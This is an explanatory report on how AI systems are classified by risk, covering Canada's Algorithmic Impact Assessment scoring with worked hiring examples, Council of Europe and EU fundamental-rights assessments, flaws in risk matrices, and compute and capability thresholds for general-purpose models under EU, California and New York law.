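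The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the revised questions. Teams now report whether biases in the training data could lead to discrimination, whether they have looked for variables that stand in for protected characteristics (as a postcode can for ethnicity), and how badly the system could affect people it wrongly overlooks. The revised text no longer includes the yes-or-no question of whether the stakes of the decision are very high, which *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) had criticised as seemingly subjective and as leaving teams no room to elaborate.

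A team that does not know an answer should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. The disadvantage of the rule is that on risk questions, a team that has not checked whether its system exchanges data with other systems gets a lower risk score than one that checked and found that it does. Some of the revised questions offer "unsure" as an answer, which may reduce this problem if the answer carries points.

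### Levels and duties

The directive defines each level by the decision's likely effect on people's rights; their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; their health or well-being; economic interests; and the sustainability of an ecosystem. Each definition also includes how long the effects usually last and whether they can be reversed. The duties in the table come from the April 2023 text, which the Secretariat has since amended.

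| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely effect | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Typical duration | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible, short-term | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of how the system works | As for Level III |
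| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | A human | A human |
| Explanation | General, for common results | To each person refused a benefit or service | As for Level II | As for Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses |
| Approval | None | None | The department's deputy head | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

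Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) also recommends involving people from affected groups in consultations on peer review at Levels II to IV, where possible.

The questionnaire assigns the level, and a department has to follow the duties for that level even if the definition of another level fits the system better.

### Scoring the applicant-ranking tool

In this section, the public agency in the running example is a Canadian federal department. The points below come from version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, the previous version. Departments have published assessments that show that version's points beside each answer, including Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a hiring pilot and Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for a payroll assistant. The earlier edition of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's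 *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page gives maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, with the same formula and bands.

| Section | The agency's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Intense public scrutiny (3); applicants not particularly vulnerable (0); stakes not very high (0); no to the remaining risks (0) | 3 |
| Algorithm | Trade secret (3); hard to explain (3) | 6 |
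| Decision | Employment (1) | 1 |
| Impact | Partial automation (2); assessments need judgement (4); someone else developed the system (4); likely reversible (2); brief effects (1); moderate effect on rights, equality, health and economic interests (2 each); little effect on ecosystems (1) | 22 |
| Data | Personal information (4), which affects decisions about the same people (2); no check yet against the agency's privacy records (1); "Protected B" security class (3); federal control (1); several sources (4); no data from internet-connected devices (0); link to other IT systems (4); training data from a third party (4); input data from the agency (1); text files (2) | 26 |
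| **Raw impact score** | | **58** |

Nearly all these values appear in the two assessments. The 3 points for an algorithm that is hard to explain follow from the section's maximum of 6. A "moderate" effect on health earns 2 points, and is assumed to earn the same for every other kind of effect.

If the agency has a mitigation score of 30, it gets no deduction. Its current score is then 58, which is 46.0 percent of 126 and places the tool at Level II. The agency must have an expert review the tool, tell applicants about it and explain rejections, but the directive would allow the tool to make the final decision.

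Changing two answers moves the tool to Level III. The agency decides that its applicants are particularly vulnerable because many are long-term unemployed, which adds 3 points. It also decides that applicants' own phones and laptops count as internet-connected devices that supply input data, which adds 4. The raw impact score becomes 65, and 65 / 126 = 51.6 percent. A human must now make the final decision, and the deputy head must approve the tool, although the ranking and its effect on a rejected applicant have not changed. Four of the seven added points come from a question about hardware.

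The agency could also return the tool to Level II without altering its risk answers. It would need to raise its mitigation score from 30 to 37, just above the 80 percent mark of 36.8. The current score would then be 65 × 0.85 = 55.25, or 43.8 percent.

### A real hiring pilot

The Secretariat's own human resources staff had a similar borderline case. They planned to use Knockri, a commercial system that transcribes candidates' recorded interview answers and scores them against a list of desirable behaviours. About 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs would be eligible. Candidates could choose a human interview instead, and an adviser would review every candidate whatever the score.

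The pilot had a raw impact score of 33 out of 126, or 26.2 percent, which is Level II. Its mitigation score was 37 out of 46, the lowest whole number that earns the deduction. This reduced the current score to 28, or 22.2 percent, and the pilot became Level I. One mitigation point fewer would have left it at Level II, where the Secretariat would have needed a peer review and a public notice. (It planned to email candidates an explanation anyway.)

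At least two of those 37 points are open to dispute. The team claimed one for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment, but did not expect to complete it until April 2024. The Secretariat released the algorithmic assessment on 28 February, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The team may have read "undertaken" as "started". It claimed another point for removing identifying details from personal information, but described deleting the information after five years instead. The pilot would not have received the deduction had it lost either point.

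Some of the risk answers are harder to defend. The team answered "no" when asked whether the system uses personal information as input, which added no points. But the same document describes candidates' audio recordings as personal information, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* confirms that Knockri assesses audio interviews. In the payroll assessment, answering "yes" added 4 points, and a follow-up answer that the information affects decisions about the same people added 2. Six more points would have raised the hiring pilot's raw score to 39. After the 15 percent deduction, its score would have been 33.15, or 26.3 percent, which is Level II.

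The team also rated the effect on individuals' economic interests as "little to no impact", partly because the number of job openings stays the same however the department selects people. That is true of applicants as a group, but not of the person who misses out on a job because of a low score. Level I may still have been reasonable for a small pilot in which a human reviewed everyone. But the level also depended on a few doubtful answers.

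### What the published assessments show

The portal holds assessments for systems that help process refugee sponsorships, work permits, passports and veterans' disability benefits, among others. The scores for any one system are easy to find. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance workload model lists a raw impact score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and an impact level of I.

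It is harder to find out how systems divide among the four levels, or whether every system that needs an assessment has one. The government released a federal AI Register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems on it, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86 percent were for internal use. The register fields they describe include each system's purpose, status, developer and data sources, but not its impact level.

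Many of the internal systems probably need no assessment because they do not contribute to decisions about anyone. But the label "internal" is not a reliable sign of this, since staff also use hiring and payroll tools that affect other people. Das and colleagues argue that the Register presents AI as reliable tooling and obscures the discretion and training that people need to run it. To find out whether a department skipped a required assessment, a reader has to compare two public sources that serve different purposes.

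The payroll assistant shows how differently teams can understand a question. Public Services and Procurement Canada designed it to help staff clear a backlog of pay problems. The department rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate" because the assistant would make staff less stressed and more satisfied. This benefit added a point to the project's risk score. The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although staff would use the assistant to correct people's pay.

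The payroll assistant's mitigation score was also exactly 37. The deduction lowered its impact score from 54 to 46, or from 42.9 to 36.5 percent, which left it in Level II. The matching mitigation scores could be a coincidence, but the cut-off gives teams a reason to look for one more safeguard they can claim. Anyone with the full set of assessments could check whether scores cluster just above the cut-off.

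Official reviews have found problems with the process too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges and risks. The Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page, which covers a fourth review that was under way in late 2024, mentions a guide to completing the questionnaire. The guide is meant partly to make departments' answers better and more consistent, which suggests that the Secretariat was not satisfied with them.

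*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* criticizes a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews for including little discussion of why the tool might produce undesirable effects. The revised questionnaire has many more boxes for written explanations, but the explanations don't affect the score, so a department can still give a weak reason and get a low score, as the hiring pilot did for economic interests.

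### Should a grave harm be one item in a sum?

Adding points lets a low score in one section offset a high score in another. In the current version, the Impact section is worth at most 52 of the 169 risk points, and the Data section is worth 55. A system that earned every Impact point and none elsewhere would score 30.8 percent. That would place it at Level II, where the directive describes impacts as moderate and likely reversible, even though the team would have chosen the worst answers on rights, health and duration. A department could then let the system make final decisions without a human. Few real systems would score nothing in the other sections, but a system with the maximum Impact score would still need at least 35 points from them to reach Level III.

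The weights of single answers can be just as odd. In version 0.10.0, a link to another IT system added 4 points, while changing the effect on health from "little to no impact" to "moderate" added 1. A link between systems can spread errors and expose data, so it deserves some points, but giving it four times as many as that change in health seems hard to justify.

Safeguards can also lower a system's impact level and so remove duties that the safeguards do not replace. In the hiring pilot, 12 of the 37 mitigation points came from questions about the audit trail, the record of what the system did and who approved it. This record is useful to candidates who appeal, but it does not tell candidates that software scored them. It still helped take the pilot to a level with no duty of notice. At the other end of the scale, a system with 145 risk points scores 85.8 percent, which is Level IV and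 requires Treasury Board approval. The deduction lowers the score to 72.9 percent, so the department's deputy head can approve the system instead. The deduction is capped at 15 percent, which limits this effect, and the prospect of it may encourage teams to add safeguards early, but the benefit to the people affected depends on which safeguards they add.

The main defence of the method is that outsiders can check it. The criticisms of the hiring pilot are possible only because the Secretariat published its answers, with the reasons and points for each. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is open-source software, so a union could enter different answers and see whether the level changes. Outsiders cannot check the totals in US agencies' inventories this way.

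A fixed score is also repeatable in a limited sense, because two teams that give the same answers will get the same level. But they may answer differently, since someone still has to decide whether losing a job is a "moderate" or "high" economic impact. With the formula, people judge individual answers instead of the overall level, so their judgement is easier to see and each mistake usually matters less. Near the boundary between two levels, however, one answer can decide the level.

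Transparency justifies a fixed, public rule, but the rule does not have to be a sum. The Secretariat could keep the points and add a minimum: if the team rates any effect on people as "very high" and the decision as irreversible, the system is at least Level III, whatever its total. Outsiders could check this as easily as the current formula. Teams would have a stronger reason to avoid the two worst answers, so reviewers would need to look closely at systems that came just short of them. But departments could no longer use good data management and a good audit trail to offset permanent harm to people.

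## Rating severity and likelihood case by case

Canada's score can put a system that does permanent harm at a low impact level if the other answers about it are good enough. Rating each harm separately avoids this. An assessor judges how severe each possible harm would be and how likely it is in a particular setting, then uses the ratings to decide what protection people need.

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's guidance on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, rates severity and likelihood case by case. The organisation's Committee of Ministers approved the method in February 2025 and the first supporting materials a year later.

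### From context to a mitigation plan

In the first of HUDERIA's four elements, context-based risk analysis, a team describes the system, its data and the people it may affect. The team then looks for risk factors, which the Council of Europe treats as conditions associated with a higher chance of harm that don't necessarily cause it. These can come from the area of use (such as a history of discrimination), the design (such as unrepresentative data) or the deployment (such as untrained staff). Next, the team lists the possible impacts and gives each a first rating.

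The last step of this analysis is triage. A team can stop there if the impacts are insignificant or unlikely, or abandon the system if its use is incompatible with human rights. The team also answers "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, such as whether an existing process would do the job with less risk and whether the organisation has enough staff and money to manage the remaining risks.

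The second element is stakeholder engagement. The team identifies the people most at risk and those with the least influence over the design. Its members consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice, then set objectives, choose a consultation method and carry it out. The Council of Europe lets the authorities or the project team decide whether to do any of this, so a team that expects criticism can skip it.

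In the third element, the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm could occur and rates it on four variables.

| Variable | Meaning | A question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm would be | Would some people suffer it more acutely? |
| Scope | How many people it would affect, and for how long | Would similar systems elsewhere add to it? |
| Reversibility | How far people could get back to their earlier situation, and with how much effort | Do some people have fewer means to recover? |
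| Probability | How likely the harm is, judging by data, expertise and context | How good is the information? |

The question about similar systems matters for hiring. If one employer's software wrongly rejects someone, that person can apply elsewhere, but if every employer in the region uses the same software, they may all wrongly reject that person.

The fourth element is a mitigation plan. The team should first try to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier situation, and only then to compensate them. The team repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

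HUDERIA leaves each team to choose how to combine the four ratings, whether by a formula, a grid, a set of rules or its own judgement. The Council of Europe suggests only that the method should account for grave harm to a few people as well as mild harm to many, and for broad, lasting effects on democracy and the rule of law. Two teams that agree on every rating could therefore reach different conclusions about the overall risk.

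### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a similar assessment comes after classification and cannot change the class. Article 27 requires certain deployers of systems classed as high-risk under Annex III to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure (*Article 27*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A public agency that uses AI to rank job applicants must do the assessment, but most private employers using the same tool do not have to. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the limited scope and the minimal procedural safeguards.

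The deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm to them and how human oversight will work. It must also plan what to do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. Article 27 sets no scale for rating the risks. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page, the deployer may, in similar cases, rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. This saves work, but a software company is unlikely to know how many low-ranked applications an agency's staff open.

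On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments, which its AI Office developed with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks for deployers willing to try the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty begins on 2 December 2027.

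A common form should make assessments easier to compare. But a deployer only has to notify the authority, not get its approval, so an agency could sign the contract first and fill in the form later. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against this and advises that the assessment should inform the decision to deploy a system instead of justifying it afterwards.

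Deployers may also reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law often requires. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives unofficial advice to researchers who apply for EU funding. It warns that data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). An agency that reuses such an assessment might therefore document carefully how long it stores CVs but say little about whom the ranking puts at the bottom.

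### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, would go further and let the setting in which a system is used determine its risk class. They object that the AI Act ties risk to broad areas of use and neglects how dangers, people's circumstances and existing protections combine. Their model comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and later research that extended its approach. They break AI risk down the same way as flood risk, where the damage depends on the water, who lives nearby, how poor they are and whether anyone has built a barrier.

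| Determinant | Meaning | Examples for AI | In the applicant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Sources of possible harm | Biased data, coding mistakes, a model that nobody can explain | Biased hiring records |
| Exposure | What the hazard can reach | Property, the environment, rights | Applicants' equal treatment and income |
| Vulnerability | What makes harm more likely or worse for those exposed | Poverty, age, ill health, weak supervision | Disability, long unemployment |
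| Response | Existing measures against the risk | Privacy law, rules on data quality | Bias tests, appeals |

Each determinant has "drivers", the facts that raise or lower it, and these can interact in three ways. In an aggregate interaction, independent drivers each add to the risk, as when a system has both a coding mistake and poor supervision. In a compounding interaction, drivers have a particular effect when combined. For example, data that underrepresent disabled people do more damage in a model that fits its training data too closely. In a cascading interaction, one driver sets off others, as when a model that nobody can explain becomes hard to predict and then hard to control.

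An AI system's risks can also combine with risks from outside it. Novelli and colleagues describe a program that misdiagnoses skin cancer in some patients because of bias. If outdated liability law leaves it unclear who must compensate those patients, they are worse off than the error rate alone would suggest.

A follow-up paper, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), connects the determinants to likelihood and severity. Likelihood rises with the hazard drivers and falls with effective responses. Severity rises with the intensity of the hazard, the sensitivity of what is exposed and the vulnerability of the people concerned.

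The final step is a test of proportionality. For each scenario, Novelli and colleagues weigh what a class would protect against what its duties would restrict. They build on the work of the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, whose "weight formula" has this usual form:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

Here I₁ is how seriously a measure restricts one value, and I₂ is how seriously another value would suffer without the measure. A is each value's importance in the abstract, and R is the reliability of the evidence. Alexy scores interference as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Suppose the high-risk duties would moderately restrict a provider's freedom to do business, while a tool without them would seriously harm equal treatment. If the other terms are equal, W = 2/4 = 0.5, and a result below 1 means the duties are justified.

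Under this model, one system could be high-risk in one scenario and minimal-risk in another. This describes the danger more accurately than a list, but a provider could not know a system's risk class before knowing the customer. Counting responses also rewards safeguards that exist only on paper, as Canada's mitigation points can.

Novelli and colleagues hoped that companies could use the model to dispute a high-risk classification. They were working from Parliament's 2023 text, which treated the significance of the risk as a separate question. On the Commission's reading of the final Act, only the four conditions in the Article 6(3) filter count, so the model is now of little use for such disputes. It could still help a company manage the risks of a system that has already been classified.

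### Why risk matrices rank risks wrongly

Many organisations combine ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other and a level such as low, medium or high in each cell. International guidance allows this and other methods. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) notes that ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management, uses the general risk standard ISO 31000 as its reference point. Under the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute, organisations record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact but decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate.

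*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that grids rating risk by likelihood and severity have mathematical faults. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two grid splits both at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.240 | Low |
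| B | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.026 | Medium |
| C | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.260 | High |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | High |

Risk A is more than nine times as large as risk B but has a lower level. Risks A and C are almost equal but are two levels apart. Risks C and D have the same level, although D is nearly four times as large as C.

Adding cells to a risk matrix makes the errors smaller but can't remove them. Risks with the same product of severity and likelihood lie on a curve that slopes downwards, since a higher severity needs a lower likelihood. The cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow that curve. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

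The grid does worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose likelihood equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with severity 0.1 then has likelihood 0.65 and a product of 0.065, and the grid rates it medium. A risk with severity 0.3 has likelihood 0.45 and a product of 0.135, and the grid rates it low. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller product than every low one, so a coin toss would rank them better. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI may well produce this pattern, with many small errors and a few disasters.

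Cox also worked out three conditions for a sensible grid, as Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every risk in the top level should be larger than every risk in the bottom level. A small rise in likelihood and severity should not move a risk straight from the bottom level to the top. Equal risks should get the same level as far as possible, at least at the two extremes. With three levels on a three-by-three grid, only one arrangement meets all three conditions. The row for the lowest likelihood and the column for the lowest severity are low, the cell for the highest likelihood and severity is high, and everything else is medium.

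Under this arrangement, if the bands are equal, a harm of the greatest possible severity counts as low whenever its likelihood is below one in three. Few people would accept that label for a 30 percent chance of wrongful imprisonment. The grid also still ranks some risks in the wrong order. It rates a risk with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.35 as medium, above the imprisonment, although the product of likelihood and severity is 0.12 for that risk and 0.30 for the imprisonment.

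*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. This is good advice for a machine with a known failure rate, but it helps much less with the first use of a hiring tool, when nobody has a reliable probability of discrimination or a unit for measuring its severity.

Another answer is that Cox's ranking errors are errors only if likelihood times severity is the right measure of risk. A regulator that cares most about grave and irreversible harm could rate every such harm as high regardless of likelihood, and publish that choice. The matrix would then record the regulator's priorities. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them.

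Cox points out that the ratings that go into the grid require subjective interpretation and that two people may reach opposite results for the same risk. Only tests of agreement between assessors can show how often this happens.

### Can rights share a scale?

Product safety engineers can often compare harms by injuries or repair costs. Rights have no such unit, and some critics think looking for one is a mistake. On this view, a right protects each person even when violating it would benefit many others, so a method that lets a gain in one place cancel a violation in another is based on a misunderstanding of rights. It is also unclear how much lost privacy would equal one case of discrimination. Novelli and colleagues accept part of this objection. They consider cost-benefit analysis an imperfect tool for the AI Act because it puts a single number, usually a market price, on everything.

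A draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to fundamental rights as well as risks to health and safety, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A provider may therefore have to consider a crushed finger and an unfair rejection in the same process.

According to Rijo, an assessor using Mantelero's method rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on the harm's likelihood, reach, severity and difficulty of repair. The method uses no common unit, numerical scores or averages across rights, so strong privacy protection cannot offset discrimination. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority released free software in October 2026 that similarly rates four risk indicators for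 each affected right.

Defenders of proportionality tests point out that courts already decide whether a serious restriction of one right is justified by a smaller gain for another, without a fixed scale for comparing them. Alexy's formula makes this reasoning explicit, so that others can challenge it. But scoring a serious interference as 4 and a moderate one as 2 assumes that the first is exactly twice as bad. With scores of 3 and 2, a close case could have a different result when the other terms in the formula also differ.

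Separate ratings seem sound for deciding what to fix in one system. They are weaker for classifying many systems, because a regulator still needs a rule for turning several ratings into one class. Taking the highest rating avoids averaging, but it assumes that "high" means the same for privacy as for equality. A regulator probably has to make that assumption, which is more modest than assuming a full conversion rate between rights.

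### Rating the applicant-ranking tool

The Council of Europe's materials cite a civil service recruitment tool as an example of a system with a high-impact function outside a safety-critical sector. They also use an employment agency that filters about 10,000 applicants a year to illustrate a "moderate" number of people. The public agency in the hypothetical case has about 5,000 applicants. The ratings below apply HUDERIA's variables and Mantelero's four levels to that case.

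| Right | Probability | Scope | Scale | Reversibility | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | High if past hiring was biased and nobody has tested the tool | Women and disabled applicants, for as long as the tool is in use | Loss of a fair chance at a job | Hard once someone else has started work | High |
| Knowing the reasons for a decision | High, since staff may be unable to explain a score | Everyone near the bottom of the ranking | Moderate | Fairly easy if staff reread the file | Medium |
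| Protection of personal data | Moderate | All applicants | Moderate, with no video or voice data | Easy to delete old files, hard to undo a leak | Medium |

The agency should treat the tool as high-risk because of its rating for equal treatment, whatever the other two ratings are. That result still depends on whether the agency counts the people affected as a share of all applicants or of disabled applicants. If 400 of the 5,000 applicants are disabled and the tool wrongly pushes 20 of them below the point where staff stop reading, it affects 0.4 percent of all applicants but 5 percent of disabled ones. HUDERIA's measure of exposure uses the 5 percent figure, which is better for detecting discrimination.

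The agency could avoid much of the harm by removing the past hiring decisions from the training data. It could reduce the rest by testing the rankings for bias and having staff read every application before rejecting anyone. If the tests went well, the rating for equal treatment might fall to medium. The tool would still be high-risk under the AI Act because it would rank people for jobs.

Another assessor might rate equal treatment as medium from the start, reasoning that rejected applicants can try again at the next vacancy. That is reasonable for someone with several other offers, but a rejection is much harder to reverse for a person who has been out of work for two years and lives in a town where the agency is the main employer.

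## Compute and capability thresholds for general-purpose models

Rating harms case by case requires a particular setting, such as one agency's hiring. A general-purpose model has no single setting, since customers may use it for anything from correcting spelling to scoring job applicants. A list of uses doesn't help much either, because such a model could fall under nearly every entry. Marcelin explains that the EU AI Act therefore regulates systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

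In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers it unfeasible to list the tasks a model must be able to do to count as general-purpose. It relies mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

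### The EU's systemic-risk class

The EU AI Act puts some general-purpose models in a stricter class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A systemic risk is one that is specific to these capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society. It must also be able to spread to products built on the model.

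Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A provider has to estimate how much compute it will use before the main training run. If it expects to pass the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the class can apply before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep counting compute, because later fine-tuning (further training on more specific material) adds to the total.

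The provider can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving the class because, in its view, a model that needs them still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

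*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act differently, treating high-impact capabilities as necessary but not sufficient for classification, so a highly capable model with near-perfect guardrails might not belong in the systemic-risk class. This reading fits the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. But the Commission's approach seems safer in practice, because a provider can weaken a guardrail after its model leaves the class, and users can often remove one from a model they can download.

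The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act are:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use;
- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences;
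- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and access to tools;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this route to ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Its training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper argues that the Commission could still designate it, partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs. However, only general-purpose models can be designated, and the Commission's criterion for these is that they generate language, images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, so the Commission would first have to make an exception.

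The scientific panel is also new. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, and they were still deciding on their first projects in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had already contributed questions to the AI Office's enquiries about incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Estimating training compute

For many language models, a provider can estimate training compute with a short formula:

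C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Act presumes systemic risk. The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, although there is no particular change in its abilities at that point.

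The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. For a model that activates only a tenth of its parameters at a time, it would overstate the compute about tenfold, so a developer would count only the active ones. A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that peak, would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

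The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, so a provider could honestly report a figure on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold.

Setting a compute threshold also means choosing which compute to count. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments doesn't count, and neither does compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

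### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws set their compute threshold ten times higher than the EU does.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
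| Result | Presumption of systemic risk | "Frontier model" | "Frontier model" |
| Does fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for the heaviest duties | The model's class | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million |

The model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be in the EU's strictest class for models but outside both state laws. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York applies its most onerous requirements, and the accompanying civil enforcement, only to large developers. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report. Companies that only build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The company that sells the applicant-ranking tool would therefore have no duties under the New York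 law.

According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the original text of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, and it defined large developers by a threshold of $100 million in compute spending. The amended definitions contain neither provision. A start-up that spends $200 million on training and earns $50 million a year would have been a large developer under the old text but is not one now. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

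Revenue shows which companies can afford compliance work, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that generic thresholds based on the developer are undesirable for now. The state laws reduce this problem by applying the revenue test only after the compute test, though a small company with a dangerous model is still exempt from the heavier duties. Illinois has since enacted a frontier-model law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

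### Companies' own capability levels

Some developers classify their models by the abilities they show in tests. They define dangerous abilities in advance, test each new model for them and commit to stronger safeguards if a model has one. Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones.

| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could help people make chemical or biological weapons that already exist | Could help people make novel ones |
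| OpenAI | "High": could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | "Critical": could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention |

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model as having reached the lower level. OpenAI's levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and also during development for models that reach Critical. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the wording may change.

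Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company can meet it by either observing or expecting a large enough speed-up. On 10 November 2026, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

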